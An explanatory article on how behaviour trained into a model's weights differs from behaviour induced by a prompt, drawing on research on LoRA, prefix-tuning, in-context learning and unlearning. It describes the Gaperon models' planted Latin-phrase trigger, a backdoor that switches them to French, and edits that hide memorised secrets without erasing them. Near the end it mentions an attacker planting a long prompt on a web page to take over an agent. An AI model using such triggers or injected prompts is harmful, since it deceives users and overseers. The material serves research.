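# Behaviour held in a model's weights and behaviour induced by a prompt: how they differ and what removes each

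## Where a model's behaviour comes from: weights and context

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. What a model writes depends on the numbers set by training (its weights) and the text it is currently processing (its context). A developer who wants an assistant to answer in French can change either. The easier way is to put an instruction at the start of every conversation. The other way is to train the model further until it answers in French without the instruction.

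In an ordinary chat, a user might not be able to tell whether the developer trained a behaviour into the model or asked for it in a prompt. The difference shows up later, when somebody deletes the instruction, argues with the assistant or trains the model again. The question "Is this behaviour really in the model?" can be about whether it survives any one of these, and it may survive one but not another.

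### Tokens, layers and context

Models read and write tokens, chunks of text about the size of a word or a piece of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. It repeats this loop, often hundreds of times, to produce a reply.

The computation happens in a neural network, which is made of simple connected units arranged in layers. A weight is the strength of a connection between two units (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), and large models have billions of weights. Training adjusts the weights, while ordinary use, which researchers call inference, uses them without changing them.

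Almost all current language models are transformers. One example is Gaperon-8B, an open French and English model with about eight billion weights, studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026). It has 32 layers and keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for every position in the text. Each layer updates that list in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and how much it takes from each depends on the text. This is how an instruction at the top of a conversation can affect a word written much later. A feed-forward step then processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the list, and after the last layer the model uses the list at the final position to compute scores for the next token. The numbers in these lists are the model's activations. The model computes them from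 the text it is given, while its weights stay the same.

The context is all the text the model takes as input when it produces the next token, including instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own earlier replies. It often opens with a system prompt, which is the term the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) uses for the instructions, guidelines and background that a model receives before the user's first message. Users often never see this text, but the network processes its tokens through the same layers as the rest of the context. If a chatbot has a "memory" feature that stores notes and pastes them into later chats, those notes are context too.

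### How training sets the weights

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The developer trains the model on a very large body of text. At each token, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet act much like an assistant.

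Fine-tuning is any further training after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with the desired replies, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make those replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the answer.

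Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular shortcut, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. If a weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps W fixed and makes the layer use W + BA, where B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together, B and A contain about 131,000 numbers, under one per cent of the number in W. After training, the developer can add BA to W, producing a single matrix the same size as W.

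Training a behaviour into a model nearly always changes its weights and leaves its architecture the same. The architecture is the layout of the network, including the number of layers, their width and how they connect. If a developer fine-tuned Gaperon-8B to be rude, it would still have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position. Even the extra matrices that LoRA adds can be merged into the existing ones. People sometimes call a trained-in behaviour "architecturally integrated", which usually makes sense only if they mean that it is integrated into the weights.

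### Asking what would have happened without the text

Every output of a model comes from both its weights and its prompt, so outputs cannot be sorted by which of the two produced them. In *Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024) write the model as a function f with two subscripts, one for the weights and one for the examples in the context. They also split the model's internals into a "weights component" and a "context component", but they stress that the split is conceptual and that the two parts cannot be located in the network. They therefore had to estimate each one with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations.

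*Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) distinguishes in-context learning from in-weights learning. A model shown "strawberry, red; banana, yellow; plum" can often supply the colour. It learns the task through its activations, without any change to its weights, so the learning does not carry over to a new conversation. In-weights learning sends prediction errors back through the network to adjust the weights, and its effects persist in every later conversation.

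We can therefore distinguish the two sources of behaviour by asking what the model would have done without the text. Let θ stand for the weights, x for an ordinary request, u for an instruction and y for a reply. The model assigns the reply a probability P_θ(y | x) without the instruction and P_θ(y | u, x) with it. The probability of a behaviour B, such as answering in French, is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that count as B. Comparing this sum with and without the instruction gives three cases.

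- B is prompt-induced if P_θ(B | u, x) is high and P_θ(B | x) is low.
- B is weight-held if training has moved the weights from θ to θ′, and P_θ′(B | x) is now high where P_θ(B | x) was low, though nothing in x asks for B.
- B is gated if, after training, P_θ′(B | x) is low but P_θ′(B | c, x) is high for some cue c, and the same cue did little before the training.

The condition about the time before training matters because, in a single finished model, gated and prompt-induced behaviour both appear with the text and disappear without it. They differ in where the link between text and behaviour came from. "Answer in French" works on any capable assistant because of what the words mean, whereas a gating cue can be any string. The distinction is slightly blurry because assistants also learned to follow instructions through training.

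### The French assistant, three ways

Imagine three assistants with English-speaking users. One has a system prompt telling it to answer in French. Another went through fine-tuning on French replies and has no system prompt. The last learned in training to switch to French whenever a certain phrase appears. Three tests pull them apart, and the likely results are these:

| Assistant | Delete the text | Add "Answer in English" | Train further on English replies |
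|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Returns to English | Two instructions compete | No French default to undo; the prompt usually still works |
| Trained | Nothing to delete; stays French | Instruction competes with the default | Default moves back towards English |
| Gated | English without the phrase | Instruction competes with the cue | The link may survive if the phrase never comes up |

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced a model similar to the trained assistant. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions, with half the answers rewritten in Spanish and half in French. When given unrelated everyday requests with no instruction about language, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. The behaviour had spread well beyond mathematics, and deleting text from the prompt could not remove it because no text there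 had caused it.

They then repeated the training with a system prompt asking for French in front of the French examples. When they removed that prompt for the test, the model reliably answered in Spanish and never in French. It had trained on the same French answers as before but had not acquired a French default. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction made the French answers unsurprising, so there was less pressure to change the model in general. This fits a trade-off Russin and colleagues describe, in which a model that already gets the answer from its context makes fewer errors, so training changes its weights less.

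The Gaperon models are a real example of the gated assistant. Their developers planted a three-word Latin phrase in 25,600 English training texts, each of which then continued in French. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that, in a test on 1,000 new English documents with the phrase present, the smallest model switched to French 91.2% of the time, the eight-billion-weight model 98.9% and the largest 99.3%.

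A fair deletion test requires a new conversation. If somebody removes the French system prompt after ten French replies, the assistant may well continue in French, because those replies are still in the context.

Adding an opposing instruction tests how strong a behaviour is but shows little about where it came from. *When the Loop Closes* (2026) points out that a new instruction does not delete earlier material from the context and only adds a competing signal. The instruction also leaves the weights unchanged, so an assistant fine-tuned to reply in French might switch to English when a user asks, but would open the next fresh conversation in French.

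French is an easy example because nothing else in the model's training conflicts with it. With other behaviours, the prompted and trained versions can differ from the start. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares a Qwen-2.5 model told to "act paranoid" with versions fine-tuned on paranoid replies. The prompted model interrupted its performance with refusals and reminders that it was only an AI. The fine-tuned models read ambiguous events as threats, added unrequested detail and left out the disclaimers. By the deletion test, the fine-tuned trait is held in the weights, but that doesn't establish whether it would have withstood an argument or another round of training.

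There is also no sharp boundary between weight-held and gated behaviour. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), how far a trained behaviour spreads depends on the persona, or character, the model was speaking as during training. Behaviour trained into the default persona tends to spread widely, while behaviour trained in a context with a distinct persona tends to stay in that context.

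### What a model can do and what it tends to do

GPT-4.1 already had the capability to write good French before this training, but it lacked the propensity, since it would hardly ever answer an English question in French unasked. The fine-tuning changed how often French appeared and probably did little to improve the quality of the French.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with more at stake. An AI system may be very good at assigning staff to tasks and still hand out responsibilities unfairly because of a bias about age or gender. It could produce the best allocation, and does when those factors are absent. The paper also says that more capability only ever helps with a task, whereas a propensity suits a task only within a certain range, and too much or too little of it does harm. In one example, a system that likes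 red must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red spoils the choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The arithmetic is trivial in both cases, so a test of arithmetic would miss the problem.

In the notation above, propensity is P_θ(B | x) across ordinary requests. Capability is roughly the highest P_θ(B | u, x) that any choice of u can produce, excluding prompts that simply give the answer. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) makes a related distinction: prompting searches within the set of behaviours a fixed model can reach, and fine-tuning changes the set. This is correct but incomplete, because much fine-tuning, including the French example, mainly changes which reachable behaviour the model produces by default.

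Elicitation means bringing out an ability the model already has, and either a prompt or light training can do it. So when a skill appears after a short fine-tuning run, the model may already have had it.

### Hidden or gone

Suppose a developer inherits the French-trained assistant and adds a system prompt saying "Answer in English". Users now see English, but the prompt has only suppressed the French default, which is still in the weights and comes back when the prompt is deleted. A behaviour has been removed only if neither prompting nor light training brings it back.

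Suppression can also happen inside the weights, where it is harder to spot. Researchers who study "unlearning" train or edit models to forget particular facts, but a major difficulty is that the facts turn out to be hidden rather than erased. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to suppress knowledge the model still holds. In the experiments of *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edit stopped a model from reciting a memorised secret, but a single step of training on the secret brought the recitation back. Edits elsewhere in the network failed within three steps. Fifty steps of training on other material left the secret's probability below 0.3%, so a tester who tried only that would have thought the secret was gone.

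The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks these outcomes by how completely the knowledge is removed. At the lowest level, the model only stops producing the material under normal prompts. At higher levels, the internal traces of the material grow weaker, and at the highest, the knowledge is absent. The survey describes complete removal as an open challenge for large models.

Testing whether a harmless, common behaviour has been removed requires a baseline. Any good assistant will speak French if asked, so following the instruction "Answer in French" doesn't show that removal failed. The fair comparison is with a model that never had the French training. If the treated model returns to French on a weaker hint, or after fewer training examples, than the comparison model needs, part of the old default remains.

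### Three meanings of persistence

In this field, "persistent" can mean that a behaviour survives challenge, as when a user objects to the assistant's French, argues against it or orders the assistant to stop. It can also mean that a behaviour lasts through a long conversation in which nobody objects and the topic changes. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) uses the word in roughly the second sense, for a stance that a model still expresses after several distracting exchanges. The experimenters needed a control prompt of equal length with no persuasion in it, because extra conversation changes what a model does even when it argues for nothing.

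It can also mean surviving further training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes editing the weights of five chat models to stop them refusing requests or to shorten their replies, then applying ordinary fine-tuning. The experimenters checked separately whether the behaviour and the edit had survived, and found that behaviour can return to normal while the edit that changed it remains in the weights.

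A behaviour can do well on one of these and badly on another. The French-trained assistant might switch to English for the first user who asks, yet open every new chat in French for years. A system prompt that the software resends with each message could remain effective through a very long conversation, yet be lost when someone edits the file that contains it.

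## How a prompt changes the computation while the weights stay fixed

When "Answer in French" is placed above a question, the model replies in French even though its weights have not changed. The instruction has to work through attention, the only step in a transformer that carries information from one position to another.

A few lines of algebra show exactly what an added instruction can change in a single attention layer. It can change less than one might expect, but it is harder to determine how far this result applies to a full-sized model.

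### One attention layer

An attention layer usually contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head has three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. When the model updates a position, the head multiplies the list of numbers at that position by W_Q to get a query. It multiplies the list at every position it can see by W_K to get a key, and by W_V to get a value. The dot product of the query with each key is a score for how well the two match. The head takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives shares that add up to 1. It then multiplies each value by its share and adds up the results to get its output. These shares are activations, although many papers call them "attention weights".

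Let x_j be the list of numbers at position j, and let e_j be the exponential of that position's score. The position's share is A_j = e_j / (e_1 + … + e_p), and the head's output is t = A_1·W_V x_1 + … + A_p·W_V x_p.

Now put one more vector, s, in front of the text. Its exponential joins the sum in the denominator of every share but appears in the numerator of none of the old ones. If s takes a share a, the other positions have 1 − a left between them, and they divide it in the same proportions as before. Each A_j becomes (1 − a)·A_j, and the new output is

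a·W_V s + (1 − a)·t

This derivation comes from *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024). The added vector cannot change which parts of the content the head attends to most. It can only scale down the old output and add a multiple of W_V s, which does not depend on the content. The content affects only the size of that multiple, through a.

Suppose two content tokens have exponentiated attention scores of 7 and 3, so they receive 0.7 and 0.3 of the attention. If we add a prefix s with an exponentiated score of 10, it receives half the attention. The content tokens' shares fall to 0.35 and 0.15, but their ratio is still 7 to 3. If the content tokens have values (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output without the prefix is (0.7, 0.3). If the prefix has value W_V s = (2, 2), the output with it is half of (2, 2) plus half of (0.7, 0.3), or (1.35, 1.15).

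Training can change W_Q or W_K, which alters the attention scores. It could swap the exponentials to 3 and 7, making the head attend mainly to the other token. No prefix, however long, can do this at this layer. A prefix of n vectors gives the head n directions to blend instead of one. But when Petrov and colleagues examined trained prefixes, the attention over the prefix positions stayed nearly constant across inputs, so the model hardly used this extra capacity.

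A soft prompt replaces the words of an instruction with vectors found by optimisation, which need not match any word in the vocabulary. Prefix-tuning trains such vectors for every layer. Both methods leave the model's weights frozen. Any text prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and any soft prompt has an equivalent set of prefixes, so the argument about what prefix-tuning cannot do also covers ordinary prompts.

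### Sorting in the other direction

Petrov and colleagues tested the limit on a transformer with one layer and one head, small enough for the algebra to describe its attention completely. They trained it to sort ten digits, each between 0 and 7, into ascending order, and it got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85%, while training a prefix of one vector with the weights frozen reached 0%. These are averages over ten runs from different random starting points.

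The attention patterns explain the gap. Before fine-tuning, the head attended first to the smallest digits to begin an ascending list. Fine-tuning reversed this, so the head attended first to the largest. With the prefix in place, the head still attended to the zeros, and the model produced a list in no particular order.

The fine-tuned model also scored 0% on ascending order, so it had lost its old skill in gaining the new one. The prefix could not cause that loss, because deleting it leaves the original weights and therefore the original 91%.

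### Past the first layer

The one-layer result assumes that the layer's input for the content is the same with and without the prompt. In a deep model, that assumption fails after the first attention layer, because the prompt has by then changed the activations at every position that can attend to it.

Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Write μ for W_V s in the first layer, and suppose for simplicity that every position gives the prefix the same share a. The second layer then receives aμ + (1 − a)t_j from position j, where it used to receive t_j. Write match(u, v) for the second layer's score when a position holding u looks at a position holding v. When position i looks at position j, the score is now a sum of four terms:

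- a²·match(μ, μ)
- a(1 − a)·match(t_i, μ)
- a(1 − a)·match(μ, t_j)
- (1 − a)²·match(t_i, t_j)

The top two terms are the same for every j, so they cancel when the head turns scores into shares. The term match(μ, t_j) varies with j, so it can change the ratio.

Suppose position i originally gave two content tokens scores of 2 and 1, so that the first got 73% of the attention going to the two tokens and the second got 27%. Let a be one half, so that every term has a coefficient of 0.25, and let match(μ, t_j) be 0 for the first token and 3 for the second. Without the terms that cancel, the new scores are 0.25 × (0 + 2) = 0.5 and 0.25 × (3 + 1) = 1. The shares become 38% and 62%, although no weight has changed.

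Fine-tuning still differs from prompting because it can change the second layer's W_Q and W_K, which can alter how particular pairs of tokens interact. The prompt's contribution depends on one position at a time, so in this example it raises the second token's score for every position that attends to it. In real models, the feed-forward steps between attention layers further complicate the prompt's effect, and nobody has a simple formula for it.

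Petrov et al. (2023) wrote in the workshop version of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that these methods "cannot learn tasks requiring new attention patterns". The 2024 paper says, more cautiously, that they "may not be able to". The later wording is better because the proof covers a single layer and the experiments use toy models.

### Another explanation for weak prefixes

Prefix-tuning performs poorly on recent language models. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute the common explanation that a prefix leaves the ratios of attention among the real tokens fixed. They trained a 32-vector prefix for Llama-2-7B-Chat and plotted the attention in its final layer, excluding the prefix's share and rescaling the rest. The pattern over the real tokens had changed a good deal.

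Wang and colleagues plotted only two inputs, one from each of two datasets. For a broader measure, they compared the internal representations of a second model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before and after tuning, using a similarity scale where 1 means no change. A 16-vector prefix lowered the similarity to 0.88 and a 64-vector prefix lowered it to 0.80, while LoRA left it at 0.998. They treated the drop in similarity as an approximate measure of changed attention. This is a loose reading, because adding a constant vector changes the representations even when the attention ratios stay exactly the same.

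Even so, their main point is right and agrees with the two-layer calculation above. The one-layer result was never supposed to hold at the final layer of a deep model.

Their own explanation starts from the same formula, a·W_V s + (1 − a)·t. If the prefix is long compared with the input, a is large, and the prefix drowns out what the user wrote. If the input is long, a is small and the prefix hardly matters. The prefix and the input compete for a fixed total, so strengthening one weakens the other. (An ordinary system prompt faces the same competition as a conversation grows.)

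To escape this, Wang and colleagues moved the prefix out of the competition. Their method leaves the attention over the input alone and adds a separate term, which the model computes from each position's query and a trained matrix M. They compared it with prefix-tuning and LoRA after training on a single example per category:

| Model and task | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
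| Llama-2-7B-Chat, emotions | 5.6% | 36.2% | 45.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, encyclopedia topics | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, dates | 21.3% | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, emotions | 21.2% | 26.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, encyclopedia topics | 82.0% | 89.5% | 96.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, dates | 52.0% | 61.4% | 76.6% |

The prefix-tuned Llama model did little better than guessing on those two tasks, choosing among 28 emotions and choosing among six possible dates. The new method clearly works better, but its success is weaker evidence about why prefixes fail. M is also more flexible than a prefix, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from that flexibility and how much from ending the competition.

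### Prompts that can compute anything

The limits so far concern how content attends to other content. A prompt can also store an answer, which the content reads by attending to the prompt. In theory, this is extremely powerful.

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that there is a single attention head, with fixed weights, that can approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired, given the right prefix. Petrov had set out to prove the opposite. His doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), which grew out of this work, describes his failed search for a pair of functions that no single transformer could be prompted to compute.

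The prefix works as a table of examples. Each of its vectors holds a point on the sphere and the target function's value there. An input attends most to the points nearest to it, because attention depends on dot products, and for vectors of equal length a larger dot product always means a smaller distance. The head returns the average of the points' values, weighted by attention. If an input gives 90% of its attention to a point with value 5 and 10% to one with value 9, the output is 5.4. Using more points and concentrating attention on the nearest ones makes the output more accurate.

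None of this requires the content to attend to itself differently, so it is consistent with the earlier theorem. Petrov and colleagues extend the construction to sequences of T inputs, using a transformer with T + 2 attention layers.

On a sphere of dimension m, the prefix length that Petrov and colleagues prove sufficient grows like (1/ε) to the power 10 + 14m + 4m², where ε is the permitted error. The theorem starts at m = 8, where the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed length by 2³⁷⁸, a number with 114 digits. A far shorter prefix may be enough, since nobody has shown that the bound is tight. The construction also uses hand-picked weights, which Petrov and colleagues say are very unlikely to result from training on real data.

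Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for hand-picked weights. They showed how to calculate a soft prompt that makes a single attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate any function in a broad class of smooth ones. They solve a set of linear equations for each prompt vector so that attention scores fall off with distance as a standard statistical smoothing method requires. Their error bound also shrinks much faster than earlier ones as the prompt gets longer. For a function with bounded slope on a two-dimensional surface, it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the prompt's length, so a prompt four times as long halves it. Reducing the error requires larger prompt vectors as well as more of them.

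An untrained network contains no information about the target function, so the prompt has to supply all of it. Hsu and Lai compute their prompt from samples of the function, and the result is a list of vectors that no one could type. Normalisation steps, which nearly all working models include, would also interfere with very large vectors. Petrov raises this problem about his own constructions.

Similarly, *Ask, and it shall be given* reports that there is a single finite transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) describes several earlier proofs that a suitable transformer exists for each class of functions and level of error. It also reports a finding of its own, which Wang and colleagues summarise as an upper limit on how much new information a model can acquire through a prompt.

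A prompt can make some transformers do anything, but a particular chatbot may not be one of them. Petrov suspects that even the best pretrained models lack this universality. He also questions how much it would matter for safety, because anyone who could write out a complete specification of a harmful function could run it elsewhere. He considers an AI agent that reads web pages a harder case, because an attacker could plant a long prompt on a page and take over the agent's actions.

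### The context as a temporary weight change

Other researchers have studied what change to the weights would have had the same effect as the prompt. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that, for any one token, adding a very simple matrix to the weights reproduces the prompt's effect exactly.

Take one token in one transformer block, and ignore for now the steps that add each result back to the running list. Let a stand for the attention layer's output at that token without the prompt. (It is a vector here, and has nothing to do with the share a above.) With the prompt the output is a + δ, so δ is the prompt's whole effect at this point. The feed-forward step begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. We want a patch ΔW that gives the same result without the prompt:

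(W + ΔW)·a = W·(a + δ)

This requires ΔW·a = Wδ. Many matrices satisfy that equation as long as a is not zero. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = W δ aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is its squared length. Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, as required, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels the denominator. ΔW is a column times a row, so it has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. It has the same form as a LoRA update in which B has one column and A has one row.

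For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1). The patch has a 1 in the lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. The token gives (1, 0) without the patch and (1, 1) with it, the same output as with the prompt.

The same patch has no effect on a token with a = (0, 1), because the patch times this vector is (0, 0) and the output stays at (0, 1). The prompt may well have affected this token too, but reproducing that effect takes a different patch. If the prompt moves the second token by δ = (1, 0), for instance, the patch needs its 1 in the upper right corner.

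The equivalent weight change generally differs from token to token, so a single fixed weight change can only approximate them all. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the theorem to every position, to later blocks and to the normalisation steps in standard transformers. Each position still gets its own update. They tested the extension on small transformers trained to fit linear relationships, and only for one step of output.

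Dherin and colleagues used similar models. In a ten-layer transformer, the run with the prompt and the run with patched weights agreed to about one part in a million. As they added examples to the prompt, the sequence of patches resembled the updates from ordinary fine-tuning on those examples. The error fell in a similar way, and the weight changes pointed in similar directions.

W is the same after the reply as before it, and the computer never calculates the patch ΔW during normal use, so the theorem doesn't show that a prompt fine-tunes the model. Removing the prompt makes δ zero, and therefore ΔW zero. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces a single matrix that applies to every token in every conversation.

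The theorem is also too general to explain why prompts are useful, because it holds for meaningless prompts and for networks with random weights. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of additions to a matrix can be written as steps of gradient descent, the procedure used in training, if one chooses a suitable quantity to minimise. Their comparison with real fine-tuning is more informative, but so far it covers only small models on a simple numerical task.

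### Selecting a computation

In most of the cases researchers have studied closely, a prompt is useful because the weights already contain a way to do the task and the prompt selects it.

To observe this in a small model, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and four heads on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the trained model did each about a quarter of the time. They then froze the weights and trained a one-vector prefix for each task. Each prefix raised accuracy on its task to between 90% and 98%.

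The same kind of prefix had failed completely at reversing a sort, but here the model had already learned heads that attend to the smallest digits first and heads that attend to the largest first. Without a prefix, the attention layer's activations did not show which task the model was about to do, but with the prefixes they separated into four clusters, one for each task. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the layer works on all four tasks at once, and that the constant vector from the prefix determines which answer the feed-forward step uses.

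Experiments on full-sized language models support the same conclusion. In 2023 Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson introduced task vectors. They showed a model a few worked examples, such as "hot, cold; big, small", and recorded its activations at one position in a middle layer. Then they gave the model a new word with no examples and inserted those activations at the matching position. In most cases the model did the task. Eric Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors the same year, which come from a small set of attention heads. They averaged those heads' outputs over many prompts for the same task and added the result to the activations on other text, which could make the model do the task there too.

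A vector of a few thousand numbers is far too small to list the opposite of every English word, so the opposites have to come from the weights. The vector only indicates that the task is to give opposites. Dherin and colleagues prove that a prompt is equivalent to a matrix patch plus a vector in blocks that add each result back to the running list, and they note that this vector closely resembles task and function vectors.

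This is good evidence about short, familiar tasks, but weaker evidence about prompts that contain a long contract or the rules of an invented game, where much of what the model needs is in the text. Selecting a task and reading information from the context can also happen together, as when a model translates a document it has never seen.

Selecting among skills the model already has can be enough for some new tasks. Petrov and colleagues trained a larger model on the same four tasks, then trained 12-vector prefixes for two new ones. The first task was to sort the digits in ascending order and add one to each, which combines two skills from training. The prefix reached 93% accuracy. The second was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. This requires counting, which none of the original tasks did, and the prefix got no higher than 1%.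 A LoRA update with the same number of trainable parameters reached 92% on the counting task.

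## What a prompt can and cannot bring out of a trained model

Petrov and colleagues could prompt their small transformer to combine two tasks from its training, but not to count, which was a new task. One way to explain results like this is to treat a prompt as evidence of which kind of text the model is continuing. Pretraining text comes from many sources, including recipes, court rulings and chess commentary, and a model predicts the next word better if it can infer the kind of text from the words so far. The words in a prompt make one kind of continuation much more likely than the others.

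*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) is an early statement of this idea. In one of its examples, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and then "Marie Curie was". Short biographies often give a person's nationality after the name, so the Einstein example points to that pattern and the model continues with "Polish". Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply similar reasoning to characters in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant.

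### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Let T be a task or character the model has learned, and D the text in its context. The account uses three probabilities:

- The prior, P(T), is the probability of T before any text arrives.
- The likelihood, P(D | T), is the probability of the text D if T is the task.
- The posterior, P(T | D), is the probability of T once D is in the context.

Bayes' rule connects them. To get the posterior for T, multiply its likelihood by its prior, then divide by the sum of the same product over all tasks:

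P(T | D) = P(D | T)·P(T) / Σ P(D | T′)·P(T′)

The prediction for the next token is an average of what each task predicts, weighted by the posteriors.

Suppose a reply should be in either French or English, the odds of French start at 1 to 99, and an instruction is 1,000 times as likely to appear before French replies as before English ones. Given that instruction, the odds of French become 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. If the starting probability were zero, no prompt could raise it.

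This is a claim about a model's predictions. The network doesn't need to contain anything that carries out the division.

### One coin and two coins

Nobody knows the prior of a large language model, so Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks on coin tosses, for which they could calculate the ideal predictions exactly. For each training sequence, they chose a coin's chance of heads uniformly at random between 0 and 1, tossed the coin 100 times, and trained the network to predict each toss from the earlier ones.

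The network never received the coin's bias, so it had to infer the bias from the tosses. The Bayesian predictor has the lowest average error on this task, so reducing the error pushes the network towards Bayesian behaviour. After h heads in n tosses, the Bayesian prediction for heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Three heads in four tosses give 4/6, or 67%.

Genewein and colleagues used two networks. One was a transformer with one attention layer, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. They then adapted each network to a new target by either finding a six-position prefix or changing weights. For the prefix, they tried all 64 possible sequences of six tosses and three kinds of optimised vectors, including soft prompts. The weight methods included full fine-tuning and, for the transformer, LoRA. They tuned on sequences of 50 tosses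 and tested on sequences of 200.

The easier target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The ideal predictor gives heads a 20% chance on every toss, whatever the earlier results. A soft prompt got both networks to this optimum, and most of the weight methods also did well. None of the 64 real six-toss sequences reached the optimum. Six tosses with one head give a prediction of 2/8, or 25%, and six with no heads give 12.5%. After either sequence, the network's predictions still shift too much with each new toss. A prefix of 100 tosses with 20 heads would give 21/102, or 20.6%, and later tosses would hardly change it. In theory, a long enough sequence of ordinary tosses always works for a single task that pretraining covered.

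The other target was a mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Each test sequence used one of them, chosen at random. Pretraining had covered both coins, but no prefix made either network's predictions optimal, and lengthening the prefix to 25 positions didn't help. A soft prompt only brought the predictions closer to the optimum. Full fine-tuning succeeded on both networks, and LoRA did on the transformer.

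After six heads and four tails, the original network should predict heads with probability 7/12, or 58%. If only the 20% and 80% coins exist, the same tosses are 16 times as likely to come from the 80% coin, and the right prediction for heads is 76%. To behave this way from the start, the network would need a posterior with two peaks, one at 0.2 and one at 0.8.

No sequence of tosses can give the posterior two peaks. After h heads and t tails, the posterior for a bias q is proportional to q^h·(1 − q)^t, which has a single peak at h/(h + t). A prefix of mostly tails puts the peak near 0.2, which is wrong for half the test sequences. A balanced prefix puts it at 0.5, a bias that no coin in the test has. A longer prefix only narrows the peak, since the variance after n tosses is at most 1/(4n). Fine-tuning can overcome this limit because it changes how the network responds to each toss.

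The proof covers only prefixes made of tosses. A soft prompt can put a network into states that no sequence of tosses would produce, so only the experiment shows that it didn't get past the limit. Genewein and colleagues also found that a soft prompt could make an untrained transformer nearly optimal on the two-coin mixture, although its predictions quickly got worse after the 50 tosses used for tuning. This is consistent with Hsu and Lai's proof about random transformers. Genewein and colleagues say that the limits of soft prompts are still unclear.

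### Mixtures and new tasks

Genewein and colleagues propose two general limits on prompting. A prompt may fail if the target is a mixture of separate tasks, even when pretraining covered all of them. It may also fail if the target includes a task that needs behaviour substantially different from anything in pretraining.

The coins test only the limit on mixtures. A coin with a bias that never came up in training wouldn't count as substantially new, because the network has seen coins with very similar biases. For new tasks, Genewein and colleagues cite Petrov and colleagues, whose counting task is a good example.

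The limit on mixtures has exceptions. If pretraining had used only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both equally probable. Genewein and colleagues also construct predictors that treat a prompt as a program specifying any mixture. They call these constructions artificial and unlike the way developers pretrain large models, but a prompt in ordinary language can do something similar. "Reply to each new user as either a pirate or a butler, and stay in character" describes a mixture in one sentence, which coin tosses cannot do. A language model might therefore manage some mixtures that the coin networks could not.

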